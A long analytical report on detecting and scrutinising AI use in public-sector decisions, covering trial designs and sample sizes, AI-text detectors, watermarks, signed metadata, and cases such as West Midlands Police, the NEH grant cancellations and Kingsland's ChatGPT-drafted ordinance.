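Asking the manager would not settle whether the summary changed the outcome, because people are poor judges of what influenced them. Her signature, even if sincere, would not settle it either, for the same reason. Similarly, medical researchers cannot prove that one patient recovered because of a pill, so they give the pill to some patients and not to others, then compare the groups. On this view, an agency that spends its whole budget on tracing documents will learn where its text came from but almost nothing about whether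 its decisions got worse. The council could test its process in three ways.

To test managers with seeded errors, the council takes closed files with a clear correct outcome, changes the AI summaries in a known way and puts the cases in managers' ordinary queues. One summary could contain a false debt, while another could be entirely true but omit the consultant's letter. The council counts how often managers open the file and reach the right outcome, and a colleague stops any letters from going out. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. The council's test shows how well managers cope with a particular fault, but not how often the assistant produces it.

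The council can measure the assistant's overall effect by withholding AI summaries from a random share of cases and having the officer write those summaries herself, as she did before. Random selection should make the two groups otherwise alike, so a difference in refusal rates larger than chance would explain is evidence of the assistant's influence.

The council can also ask a second reader to decide some cases from the full file, without seeing the summary or the first decision. Two people sometimes disagree after reading the same file, so the council also needs two people to read some files in full. If full-file readers disagree with each other in 10% of cases, but with managers who read only a summary in 16%, the summary probably accounts for most of the extra six percentage points. Staff can then check the disputed cases for the page the summary left out, and correct a wrong refusal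 before the family receives it.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the council refuses 30% of applications when officers write the summaries and wants to know whether AI summaries raise this to 33%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is really no difference (5% significance). It also wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power). The standard formula for the number of cases in each group is:

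**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.33 × 0.67) ÷ (0.33 − 0.30)²**

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square of their sum is about 7.85, using the unrounded values. The middle bracket, 0.4311, reflects how much refusals vary by chance. Multiplying 7.85 by 0.4311 and dividing by the squared difference, 0.0009, gives about 3,760 cases in each group, or 7,520 in all. Smaller differences need many more cases because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

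| Refusals without AI | Refusals with AI | Cases in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 31% | about 33,300 |
| 30% | 33% | about 3,760 |
| 30% | 35% | about 1,370 |
| 30% | 40% | about 350 |

A council that sends 1,000 refusals a year at a 30% refusal rate decides about 3,300 applications a year, so it would need more than two years to detect a three-point rise in that rate. Over one year, the rise would mean about 100 extra refusals, which nobody reading one file at a time would notice.

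A small test can also give false reassurance. With 350 cases in each group, the council would detect a three-point rise only about one time in seven, so finding no significant difference would not show that the assistant was safe.

The refusal rate alone cannot show whether decisions got better or worse. Officers may previously have accepted too many weak claims, in which case a rise could be an improvement. Errors can also cancel out. If AI summaries led the council to refuse 50 families it should have accepted and accept 50 it should have refused, the rate would not change.

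Second readers would reveal those errors, and this test needs fewer files because each case provides its own comparison. If the two decisions differ in 15% of cases, about 1,300 files are enough to detect a net three-point rise at the same significance and power. Reading 1,300 full files at an hour each would still take one person most of a working year. The readers must also be chosen at random from the same pool as the managers, or the test may only show that one group is stricter.

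### Fairness, behaviour and small agencies

Random withholding can seem unfair to applicants, because a family could lose a home after its file was randomly assigned to the worse procedure. Supporters reply that the council does not yet know which procedure is worse, and that it already treats families differently if it gives Copilot to one team months before another. If the council chose the order of the teams by lot, it could use that delay to compare the procedures, although it would need more cases than if it randomised individual files, because decisions within a team tend to be alike.

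The reply no longer holds once the council has good evidence that one procedure is worse. If a check of old files shows that the assistant often omits medical letters, the council should fix that before it runs a trial on people who need housing. In any trial, it should also decide in advance what would make it stop early, and tell applicants that the trial is under way. A second-reader test raises fewer concerns, because every family gets at least the usual procedure and some get an extra check.

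Managers who expect seeded errors may also open more files than usual, which would make ordinary checking look better than it is. The council could reduce this problem by running the test for a long time, with few seeded cases, and telling staff that such cases exist but not which ones they are. If managers stay more careful, applicants benefit, even though the measurement is less accurate. Using the results to rate individual managers would encourage them to hunt for the seeded cases.

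Withholding has a different weakness, because an officer without the approved summary may paste the file into ChatGPT on her phone. If this happened in a fifth of the withheld cases, and ChatGPT had the same effect as the approved tool, a real difference of three points would be measured as 2.4 points. The council would then need about 5,900 cases in each group instead of 3,760.

Small agencies may not have enough cases for the main trial. An office that decides 200 cases a year would need more than 37 years to complete it. The office could pool its results with others that use the same assistant, but they would need similar settings, requests and rules for the combined result to be useful. Even a two-year trial at a large council may be too slow, because the supplier may replace the model before it ends.

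Testing the summaries alone is a practical substitute. A larger council could count missing medical letters from its logs. A small office could instead have the assistant summarise each of 100 closed files twice, with the letter on page 3 and then on page 43, and count how often the summary omits it. It could also change the applicant's gender, as Rickman did. Because the files are closed, the test affects no applicants, and staff can repeat it whenever the supplier updates the model. It cannot show how managers would respond to the summaries, but an assistant that omits a third of the letters on page 43 needs fixing regardless.

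A test also offers little to a family whose case the council has already decided. If the main trial found that refusals rose by three percentage points among 3,760 cases with AI summaries, the council would know that it had refused about 113 more families than it otherwise would have, but not which ones. It would have to reread the refusals from that group. The trial's assignment list would identify those files, but for refusals from before the trial, the council could find the ones with an AI summary only if someone had recorded which they were.

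## Whether AI-written text can be identified afterwards

The council has thousands of old letters and summaries, and no record of which ones AI helped to write. If software could reliably identify those, the council could do without logs and declarations, and test the documents in a file only after a complaint.

A finished document can contain four kinds of evidence that AI helped write it. Its wording may resemble AI output closely enough for a trained detector to flag it. It may carry a watermark, a hidden pattern that the AI company builds into the wording. The file may have signed metadata, a record of its origin with a digital signature that exposes later changes. A careless user may also leave in a chatbot's opening phrase, a stray prompt or an invented reference.

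### How detectors work

A detector learns from examples of human and AI text. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) built one that is unusually easy to inspect. They took 1,400 British ministerial statements and 1,400 Swedish parliamentary motions from 2014 to 2020, before ChatGPT existed. An AI model summarised each text, and a model then wrote a new full text from the summary. The human and AI versions therefore covered the same subjects and differed mainly in wording.

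The detector gives a weight to each word and each pair of neighbouring words. The weight is positive if the word is more common in the AI versions and negative if it is more common in the human ones. To classify a new text, the detector adds up the weights:

**score = starting value + sum of (weight × number of occurrences)**

The detector labels a text "AI" if it scores zero or more. No single word determines the result, and a writer accused of using AI can see which words counted against them. Many other detectors are neural networks, which don't show how each word affected the result.

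The detector was right about 95% of the English paragraphs and 97% of the Swedish paragraphs that the researchers had kept out of its training. It wrongly flagged 6.2% of the human-written paragraphs in English and 4.3% in Swedish as AI-written. It did much better with whole texts, flagging only one of roughly 770 British statements from 2021.

Those were favourable conditions, because the AI test paragraphs came from the same models as the training examples and nobody had edited them. The researchers also left out paragraphs of fewer than 30 words, since short texts are easier to misclassify. Their results therefore don't cover a five-word sentence like "You supplied no medical evidence", the most damaging one in the housing refusal.

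Detection is even harder in official letters, because staff reuse the same formal paragraphs for years. Suvanto and colleagues cite research in which general detectors performed poorly, while detectors for one type of document were almost perfect. The council might therefore do better to train its own detector on letters written before ChatGPT, though it would have to retrain the detector as AI models change.

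Some detectors have also mistaken the work of non-native writers for AI text. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges this problem, which research identified in 2023. Current detectors may make the mistake less often, but if they still do, they would repeatedly and wrongly flag the same few caseworkers in a housing office.

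The commercial detector Pangram has a better reputation than most. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, cite independent evaluations in which it matched expert human readers and performed well on AI text that had been paraphrased or edited to look human. They still describe AI detectors in general as brittle, and Pangram partly funded their study. In several experiments that Suvanto and colleagues cite, readers without special experience identified AI text 50% to 55% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing.

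Editing weakens the evidence by replacing AI wording with the editor's own, but many officials will not edit much. Participants in the experiment by Hazra and colleagues changed AI abstracts less than human ones when nobody told them the source, and over a third of the physicians sent faulty drafts exactly as the AI wrote them. A detector will therefore often have plenty of AI wording to analyse. It is most likely to miss drafts that an official has thoroughly rewritten or that somebody has deliberately disguised.

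### False alarms when AI use is rare

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written documents and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. The council runs it on 10,000 documents. Whether it should believe a flag depends on how many of the documents AI wrote:

**share of flags that are correct = (AI share × detection rate) ÷ (AI share × detection rate + human share × false-alarm rate)**

If AI wrote 20% of the documents, the detector flags 1,800 of the 2,000 AI documents and 80 of the 8,000 human ones. If AI wrote 1%, it flags 90 of the 100 AI documents and 99 of the 9,900 human ones, so a flag is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. The last two rows of the table use a false-alarm rate of 6.2%, the figure for single English paragraphs in the parliamentary study.

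| AI share | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 1,800 | 80 | 96% |
| 1% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 20% | 6.2% | 1,800 | 496 | 78% |
| 1% | 6.2% | 90 | 614 | 13% |

If each document had a different author, a manager who disciplined staff because of these flags would wrongly accuse 80 people, even in the case shown in the first row. She would also miss 200 AI-written documents. A flag is a reason to ask the officer what happened or to look for a log entry, but it should not settle the matter.

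The manager also needs to know the AI share to interpret a flag, but that share is what she wanted to find out. If she knows the two error rates, she can get a fair estimate of it from the total number of flags, though she still can't tell which documents are AI-written. In the first row, the detector flags 18.8% of documents. Subtracting the 1% false-alarm rate and dividing by 0.89, the difference between the detection and false-alarm rates, gives an AI share of 20%.

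### Estimating the AI share of a whole collection

Researchers can also estimate the AI share directly from word frequencies, without classifying any document. They treat the collection as a mixture of human and AI text, where *a* is the AI share:

**observed frequency = (1 − a) × human frequency + a × AI frequency**

Suppose the word "crucial" appears in 2% of the sentences council staff wrote before ChatGPT, and in 12% of the sentences an AI writes on the same subjects. If it now appears in 4% of sentences, and *a* is the share of sentences written by AI, then 4 = (1 − *a*) × 2 + *a* × 12, so *a* is 0.2, or 20%. One word is a poor guide because people's vocabulary changes anyway, so researchers use many words and choose the value of *a* that makes the observed pattern of word use most likely.

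Liang and colleagues applied this method to 15,919 English-language press releases from the United Nations' country teams. They took the frequencies for human writing from releases published in 2019 and had an AI model write the comparison texts. The estimated AI share rose from 3.1% in the first quarter of 2023 to 10.1% in the third, and reached 13.7% in the third quarter of 2024.

Those figures are probably a little high for text of the kind the researchers tested. The method gave an estimate of 2.5% for UN releases with no AI text, and 13.1% when the true share was 10%. If the same error applied in 2024, the 13.7% would correspond to a true share of about 10.6%, and the 3.1% from early 2023 to almost nothing. The researchers still regard their estimates as a lower bound, because the method cannot reliably detect AI text that people have heavily edited. The rise is much larger than the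 measured error, so it is hard to explain without AI use.

Suvanto and colleagues instead counted the parliamentary texts that their detector flagged. It flagged 0.1% of British written statements from 2021 and 2.1% of those from the first four months of 2026. Among Swedish motions, the share rose from 0.03% in the 2021–22 session to 6.5% in 2025–26. The researchers searched all these texts for words such as "ChatGPT" and "Copilot", read the matches, and found none that disclosed AI use.

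They also counted texts with at least one suspicious paragraph, using a stricter score to limit false alarms. The British share rose from 2.4% in 2021 to 15.5%. The 2021 figure must consist of false alarms, since it predates ChatGPT. The share had already reached 3.5% in 2022, although ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that November. With about 770 statements a year, that increase could be chance, or the false-alarm rate could be rising as ministers write about new subjects. A rising false-alarm rate would explain part of the later increase, though surely not most of it.

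Atkinson and O'Bryan ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese government-related sources. It found almost no AI text in the documents from 2021. By early 2026, four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of it. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and writes many of the country's AI rules, had one of the highest scores among the Chinese sources.

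| Collection | Measure | Earliest figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN press releases (Liang and colleagues) | Estimated share of text | 3.1%, early 2023 | 13.7%, third quarter of 2024 |
| British written statements (Suvanto and colleagues) | Whole texts flagged | 0.1%, 2021 | 2.1%, early 2026 |
| Swedish motions (Suvanto and colleagues) | Whole texts flagged | 0.03%, 2021–22 | 6.5%, 2025–26 |
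| *Military Review*, a US Army journal (Atkinson and O'Bryan) | Average share of each document flagged | Near zero, 2021 | 10%, early 2026 |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (Atkinson and O'Bryan) | Average share of each document flagged | Near zero, 2021 | 13%, early 2026 |

Pangram found no AI text in two American sources close to policymaking: news releases from the White House science office, and documents mentioning AI in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The Federal Register result is more informative because it covers 86 documents from 2026, while the science office result covers only five releases. Even if 45% of the office's releases had contained AI text, a random sample of five would include none of them about one time in 20.

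All these collections consist of texts written for publication, and none contains letters deciding individual cases. The percentages are also far below the share of public employees who say in surveys that they use AI. These figures are compatible, because people use AI for many tasks besides writing the published text, and editors may remove its wording.

A council could check its officers' declarations of AI use by applying the mixture method to its own refusal letters, with letters from before ChatGPT as the human sample. Suppose it estimated that AI wrote 30% of the text in this year's letters, but the letters declared as AI-drafted made up only 10% of the text. At least two thirds of the AI text would then be undeclared. The council could make this check without accusing anyone.

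The estimate could overstate officers' use of AI. Officers who read AI text all day may pick up its vocabulary, which would make their own writing look AI-written. Letters also quote applicants, who use AI too. For example, Liang and colleagues estimated that AI wrote or substantially changed nearly 18% of the text in complaints to the US consumer finance regulator by August 2024. The council should remove quotations and standard paragraphs before counting words.

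### The statistics of a watermark

A detector has to guess from style, whereas a watermark is a signal deliberately added to the text. An AI model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and usually has several reasonable choices for the next one. In one well-known design, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half at each step, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose green tokens. Someone with the key can check for the watermark by counting the green tokens, though readers won't notice it.

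A person who doesn't know the key should hit green about half the time. The test measures how far the count, *G*, exceeds half of the total number of tokens, *T*:

**z = (G − 0.5T) ÷ √(0.25T)**

If 130 of 200 tokens are green, *z* is (130 − 100) ÷ 7.07, or about 4.2. The table shows how quickly the evidence weakens. In the second row, an officer has replaced half the tokens with her own, and half of hers are green by chance. The third row is a short passage with the original proportion of green tokens.

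| Passage | Green tokens | z | Chance of so many without a watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited | 130 | 4.2 | Less than 1 in 50,000 |
| 200 tokens, half replaced | 115 | 2.1 | About 1 in 50 |
| 40 tokens, unedited | 26 | 1.9 | About 1 in 25 |

For a long, unedited passage, a watermark is much better evidence than a detector's score. The council could set a high threshold and have almost no false alarms, whether AI use was common or rare, and non-native writers would be at no special risk. Watermarking works less well for formal letters, because a model that has to reproduce a statutory phrase has no choice of tokens and so cannot favour the green ones.

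The greater difficulty is that the test works only if the AI company put a watermark in the text and lets the council check for it. Suvanto and colleagues note that the method relies on whoever deploys the model to provide the technology. An office whose staff use Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT might need three tests, and an officer could avoid them all by using a model without a watermark. Finding no watermark therefore doesn't show that a person wrote the letter.

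### Signed metadata

Signed metadata describes a file, not its wording. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Software that follows the standard records what created the file and how people or programs changed it. It also calculates a hash, a short code derived from the protected content, and signs the record with a private key. Anyone can then check the signature against a public certificate and recalculate the hash, which will differ from the original if someone has altered the content since the signing.

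A valid signature is strong evidence of where a file came from, provided the signer is trustworthy. Signatures work well for photographs and videos, which people usually share as files. They are much less useful for office work, where a housing officer, for example, copies text from one window to another and leaves the signature behind. If her word processor then signs the finished letter, the new signature may show only that the word processor saved it.

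The word processor could record in signed metadata that Copilot supplied three paragraphs, which would give the council a provenance log attached to the letter. But the software would have to record the AI use when it happened, so signed metadata is a way of keeping a log and cannot replace one.

### Leftover chatbot text

Leftover chatbot text can be spotted without special technology, and it has provided the clearest proof of AI use in official documents. In June 2026 the office of Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of the US House of Representatives, submitted a summary of an amendment to a defence bill with a chatbot label still in it. According to Raw Story's *Backlash as GOP lawmaker doubles down on using AI on bills* (2026), her office had used Anthropic's Claude to draft the summary. The label is good evidence that AI was used for the summary, but it does not show that Claude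 wrote the amendment itself.

In June 2025 a judge in the Argentine province of Chubut sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for robbery. The defence appealed, arguing among other things that the judge should not have accepted security-camera footage and an expert's comparison of it with the defendant and his car. The appeal judges found a sentence just above the part of the ruling that dealt with those objections, stating that section IV was re-edited and "ready to copy and paste".

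In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel annulled a conviction in October and ordered a new trial. The appeal judges did not know which AI assistant the trial judge had used or what he had asked it, so they could not trace his reasoning, and they thought he had probably delegated the decision. Neither side had raised the use of AI. According to the lead opinion, the appeal judges would never have discovered it without a sentence left over from the assistant.

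The Superior Tribunal de Justicia, Chubut's highest court, reversed the annulment five months later, on 13 March 2026, in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. The court confirmed that provincial rules requiring judges to review AI output critically are binding, but held that breaking them does not in itself void a ruling. For that, the defence must have suffered concrete harm or the judge must have violated a constitutional guarantee. Courts review the reasons a judge gives, and judges do not have to account for the materials they consulted. The court sent the case back to a new panel of appeal judges to decide the defence's original objections.

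This is close to the Canadian court's reasoning in *Haghshenas*, and it strengthens the legal side of the sign-off view. It also limits what identifying AI text can achieve. The Argentine judges had about as clear a trace of AI use as a finished document can contain, but it was not enough to overturn the verdict.

An agency can search its whole archive for phrases like this one in an afternoon, and few matches will be false alarms. The count will be a minimum, because anyone who rereads a letter is likely to delete such a phrase. Invented references are harder to interpret because a careless person can also misquote a ruling. That is why nobody could say where the phantom quotation in the Canadian refugee case came from.

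Most AI-written text contains no trace of how it was written. *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026) describes how the manager of Kingsland, a small town in Georgia, used ChatGPT to draft local laws, including one on data centres. The council passed that law unanimously, and one member praised it while saying they didn't know who had put it together. People learned of ChatGPT's role from the manager's chat logs, not from the text of the law.

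### After copying, editing and summarising

The four signals are lost in different ways. An officer who retypes an AI paragraph word for word removes any signed metadata but keeps the watermark, because it is in the choice of words. Reading the paragraph and then writing a shorter version removes nearly all trace of the signals.

| Signal | Retyped word for word | Edited | Summarised by a person |
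|---|---|---|---|
| Style that a detector recognises | Remains | Weakens as more words change | Mostly disappears |
| Watermark | Remains | Weakens as more words change | Disappears |
| Signed metadata | Disappears | Depends on whether the software records the edit and signs again | Disappears |
| Chatbot phrases and stray prompts | Remain unless the typist notices | The editor usually deletes them | Disappear |
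| Invented facts and references | Remain | Remain unless the editor checks them | May remain |

If an officer uses an AI model to shorten an AI-written text, the new version may have its own style and watermark. A test would then show that a model wrote the final version, but not that the original was also AI-written.

Invented facts are the most durable sign of AI writing, since the false £1,400 of arrears would remain however often someone reworded the summary. But a person could also have typed the wrong figure, so the error would not show that AI wrote the summary.

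### AI text that an official read but did not copy

All these methods provide evidence about who or what wrote the words in a document. The housing manager might have read the AI summary on her screen, closed it and typed the refusal letter herself. A detector would correctly classify her letter as human-written, and the letter would contain no watermark, metadata or residue from the summary. She would still have refused the family without learning about the consultant's letter. A detector would also find no AI-written text in the essays of people in the autocomplete experiment who accepted no suggestions but still moved towards the AI's position.

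The opposite mistake is just as easy. If an officer reads all 60 pages, reaches her own decision and asks Copilot to tidy her prose, every detector may flag her letter. Atkinson and O'Bryan write that detection still needs technical improvements, including the ability to tell drafting apart from editing or summarising. Even a detector that could do this would miss the summary the manager read and closed, because none of the summary's words are in the letter. The family would need a copy of the summary to find out what it left out.

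## Whether outside scrutiny can find hidden AI use

If the refusal letter shows no sign of the AI summary, the family depends on somebody making the council produce it or explain what happened. Courts, legislatures, auditors and journalists can all ask for documents or answers. Three cases, involving an English police force, an American grants agency and a small city in Georgia, show how well such requests work when officials have used a general-purpose AI tool without telling the public.

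### The match that never took place

In October 2025 West Midlands Police briefed Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group on a football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The group agreed to bar Maccabi's fans. The force had cited as evidence an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place.

MPs on the Home Affairs Committee questioned the chief constable, Craig Guildford, in December and again on 6 January 2026. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that he told them, "We do not use AI." He said an officer had found nothing in the football intelligence systems and had "basically Googled" for earlier matches. Later that month he wrote to the committee's chair that the West Ham match "arose as result of a use of Microsoft Copilot". He said he had learned this only recently, while the force was preparing for an inspection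 by the police inspectorate, and had not meant to mislead anyone.

If that is true, the MPs asked the right question, but the chief constable didn't know the answer. A chief constable can tell a committee only what his force has found out. A log might have helped. If the force used a version of Copilot that Microsoft logs, with auditing switched on and the default retention of 180 days, an entry from October would have lasted until April, and somebody could have searched for it before he gave evidence.

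The inspectorate's main finding was "confirmation bias" in the force's decision-making, which the acting chief constable, Scott Green, accepted when the local police commissioner questioned him, according to The JC, a Jewish newspaper. The force had also claimed that hundreds of Maccabi fans had targeted Muslim communities in Amsterdam and that 5,000 officers were needed to contain them. Dutch authorities called these claims exaggerated or inaccurate. Computing attributes only the claim about the West Ham match to Copilot.

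This makes the AI's influence on the ban hard to judge. A force that already saw the visiting fans as the danger might have recommended the ban without the invented match. The same bias could explain why nobody checked whether a match that fitted the argument had taken place.

Guildford retired in January under pressure to resign. Green turned Copilot off across the force and referred the matter to the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious complaints about the police. He said the referral was "very specific about how AI was being used", so by then the force knew much more than it had told MPs a few weeks earlier. The Home Affairs Committee published a report on the ban, and West Midlands Police (2026) replied on 23 February.

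The IOPC has taken the longest and collected the most evidence. On 26 August 2026 it announced that it had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence, including emails, messages and minutes, and had told Guildford, three serving officers and a staff member that it was investigating their conduct. It informed MPs the same day in its *Letter from the Independent Office for Police Conduct* (2026). The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The IOPC also thinks Guildford may have failed to make sure anyone properly examined such an influential document. It has not yet decided whether any of the five has a case to answer.

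These allegations fit the sign-off view closely, because the investigators are asking who should have checked the briefing.

### 1,162 grants and one prompt

The National Endowment for the Humanities is the US federal agency that funds work in the humanities, including by historians and museums. On 2 April 2025 it cancelled more than 1,200 grants. Its chief information officer wrote to grantees linked to Dartmouth College that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had cancelled their awards, and that the agency's staff "didn't realize it was happening".

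Three scholarly associations sued on 1 May, and one of them, the American Historical Association, has published the evidence in *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit*. It shows that Justin Fox, a member of the DOGE team, gave ChatGPT the descriptions of 1,162 grants with one fixed prompt, which began, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He asked for a factual answer of less than 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. He listed ChatGPT's explanations in a spreadsheet as the "DEI Rationale".

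This goes further than the drafting and summarising in the housing file, because ChatGPT was sorting the grants. But Fox was still using a general-purpose chatbot, and the wording of his request mattered more than usual because ChatGPT applied it 1,162 times. The agency's staff had rated grants for DEI involvement as low, medium, high or not applicable. Because Fox's prompt used the words "at all", even a grant with a slight connection could get the same "Yes" as one with a strong connection. An answer of 120 characters has room for about 20 words of explanation.

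Besides ChatGPT, Fox used the staff ratings and a "Detection List" of keywords, including "tribal", "melting pot" and "equality". Two senior officials at the agency also drew up a list of grants to keep. A particular grant might therefore have been terminated because of a keyword, a rating or ChatGPT's answer. Somebody with the spreadsheets could narrow this down by counting the terminated grants that staff had rated "not applicable" and ChatGPT had marked "Yes", since those are where the AI most plausibly made the difference.

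The associations got this evidence because a lawsuit gave them powers that most people lack. American courts usually review an agency's decision on the agency's own record, and since the *Morgan* cases they have discouraged questioning officials about their reasoning. In this case, however, two DOGE staff and two agency officials testified on video in January 2026. The associations also asked the court to penalise the deletion of Signal and text messages. Fox had saved ChatGPT's answers in a spreadsheet, so his exchange with it left better evidence than some of the conversations between people.

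On 7 May 2026 a federal judge ruled for the associations on all counts, finding the termination of more than 1,400 grants "unlawful, unconstitutional, ultra vires [beyond legal powers], and without legal effect". The associations had argued that DOGE had no authority to end the grants and that the way it chose them violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

Neither argument depends on AI. If Fox had carefully read all 1,162 applications himself, he would have had no more power to cancel them. ChatGPT's answers were evidence of how he made his choices. The ruling is therefore much more useful as an example of how a court can uncover AI use than as a precedent for challenging it. The associations had also lost the part of their case about the dismantling of the agency's programmes and the cuts to its staff, and they appealed against that ruling in August 2025.

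The evidence reached the public 11 months after the terminations, with three national organisations paying for lawyers. The family in the housing case could not expect to obtain evidence this way over one refusal.

### A data centre law in Kingsland

Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, which has about 20,000 residents, drafted local laws with ChatGPT. *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), Steven Hsieh's investigation for the AI publication Transformer, reconstructs how the city got its data centre law. On 23 December 2025, Spell took rules that DeKalb County had considered for its own data centres and asked ChatGPT to rewrite them for Kingsland. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. It wrote and edited most of the final document, including the standards for water and noise.

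The council passed the law 3–0 on 9 March 2026, with one member absent. Raw Story's *Reword this without sound like we broke the law* (2026) points out that it allowed data centres of more than 100,000 square feet in light and "heavy industrial" zones, although Kingsland has no heavy industrial zone. Anyone could have caught that by comparing the draft with the city's code. The law also let the city manager waive a rule on cooling systems. That clause may have come from DeKalb's text, from ChatGPT or from Spell, and only a saved exchange could show which.

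The law's main problem was that Kingsland had not held the public hearing Georgia requires before a zoning decision. Spell maintains that the city may not have needed one. Eleven days after the vote, a businessman asked the city to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centres. In April, Spell met Emily Floore of St. Marys Riverkeeper, a local environmental group, and learned at the meeting that there had been no hearing. Later that day, while working on an email to her, he asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law".

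By early May the plan was failing. The commander of a nearby submarine base had urged the city to wait, and the businessman withdrew his request. *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (News4JAX, 2026) reports a public notice in which Spell apologised for an "unintentional procedural oversight" and the city proposed suspending the law for 90 days. Spell was also recommending a moratorium on data centres, according to *Camden set to vote on data center moratorium amid Kingsland rezone vote* (The Current GA, 2026). The council later rescinded the law, according to *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (Downing, 2026).

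The city had acknowledged the mistake and moved to suspend the law more than six months before Hsieh's article revealed who had drafted it. A local campaigner who knew about the hearing rule was enough to expose the mistake. Supporters of sign-off can fairly cite this case.

The chat history revealed AI use that the dispute over the hearing had not. Spell gave Hsieh an export of 1,974 sessions from his free ChatGPT account, from November 2023 to September 2026, or about 56 a month. In one session, ChatGPT offered to expand a draft on water backflow into a full ordinance, then to add a schedule of fees, then to write a guide for staff. Spell answered "yes" each time, and the city adopted the package almost unchanged two weeks later. The water superintendent told Hsieh that a $25 annual fee in the package should have been a one-time charge. Nobody had campaigned about backflow, and the error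 might have gone unnoticed for years.

Spell told Hsieh that every ordinance gets human review. AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026) casts doubt on this, noting that some sessions lasted only three minutes before the text went onto the council's agenda. It also reports that one anti-discrimination policy passed with only its contact details changed, four days after a single prompt. A short session proves little by itself, because Spell could have printed the draft and read it at his desk. The backflow fee is stronger evidence that whatever review took place was inadequate.

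The institute also reports that nobody told the council about ChatGPT before it voted and that Kingsland has no documented policy on AI. If the member who praised the data centre draft had known where it came from, they might have asked whether anyone had checked the zones against the city's own map.

### Requests for prompts under freedom of information law

In the autumn of 2026, Hsieh sent more than 150 requests to over 120 local governments, asking for chatbot sessions that officials had used in writing laws. Some refused, citing legal privileges, and many were still searching when he published. A handful sent screenshots of a few chats. Only Kingsland delivered a full history, a success rate of less than 1%.

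A reporter in Washington state had much more success the year before, obtaining thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs through public records requests. Sanford (2025) used them for a two-part investigation, *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*. According to the Online Journalism Awards' *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*, officials had used ChatGPT for policy documents, talking points, replies to residents and responses to audit recommendations. Records laws can therefore reach prompts when officials have kept them and the agency is willing to search for them.

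In principle, British law helps outsiders find hidden AI use. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers information that a public body holds in any recorded form, which should include a saved prompt. In March 2025 the magazine *New Scientist* used the act to obtain ChatGPT exchanges by Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. His department first refused to release his whole ChatGPT history because it mixed personal and official use, but released the official part after the magazine narrowed its request.

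One department's release does not bind other public bodies, but it makes it hard to argue that the act excludes prompts as a category. The act can also cover official information in a private account if the official holds it on the public body's behalf. The body then has to trust that official to search the account and hand over what they find.

Staff time is a more practical obstacle. A British council may refuse a request if finding and extracting the information would take more than 18 hours. If an official had a history as long as Spell's, separating official use from private at two minutes a session would take about 66 hours, so the council could refuse. A request for the exchanges behind one named policy would be much more likely to succeed, but the requester would have to know which policy to name.

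Public bodies can also resist saying whether they used AI, as HMRC did for more than a year and a half. A request can produce only records that still exist. Slides from a meeting on AI run by the State of Georgia list "transitory by default" among the trends in rules for keeping AI logs. An office that followed this trend could lawfully delete most prompts before a reporter asked for them. The National Archives' August memo leaves federal agencies room to do much the same. In Britain, destroying information to prevent its release is an offence only after somebody has requested it.

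The housing family should probably use data protection law instead, which entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, normally within a month and free of charge. The one-page summary is about the family, and so is most of the exchange that produced it. They could ask for everything the council holds about them without having to suspect that the officer used AI. They would get the summary only if the council had kept it and searched the right places, including the mailbox folder where Copilot exchanges are stored.

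### AI in American rulemaking

Rules that apply to everyone leave a better public record than individual decisions do. An American federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and answer the significant ones when it issues the final version. A court can then compare the agency's explanation with what people submitted. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court did not need to know who had drafted the regulator's explanation to overturn the repeal of a car safety requirement. It did so because the regulator had not considered an obvious alternative, requiring airbags.

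In *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, Newhouse (2026) reports increasing concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend, while the Trump administration is trying to remove many regulations. How serious the concern is depends on the stage at which an agency uses AI.

If an AI assistant summarises 20,000 public comments and drops an argument about the cost to rural hospitals, the hospitals can see that the final rule never answers them, because they know what they submitted and have a reason to check. The housing family can't make the same check, because the letter does not list the evidence the manager considered. When AI drafts the agency's explanation, a court can test the reasoning in the usual way.

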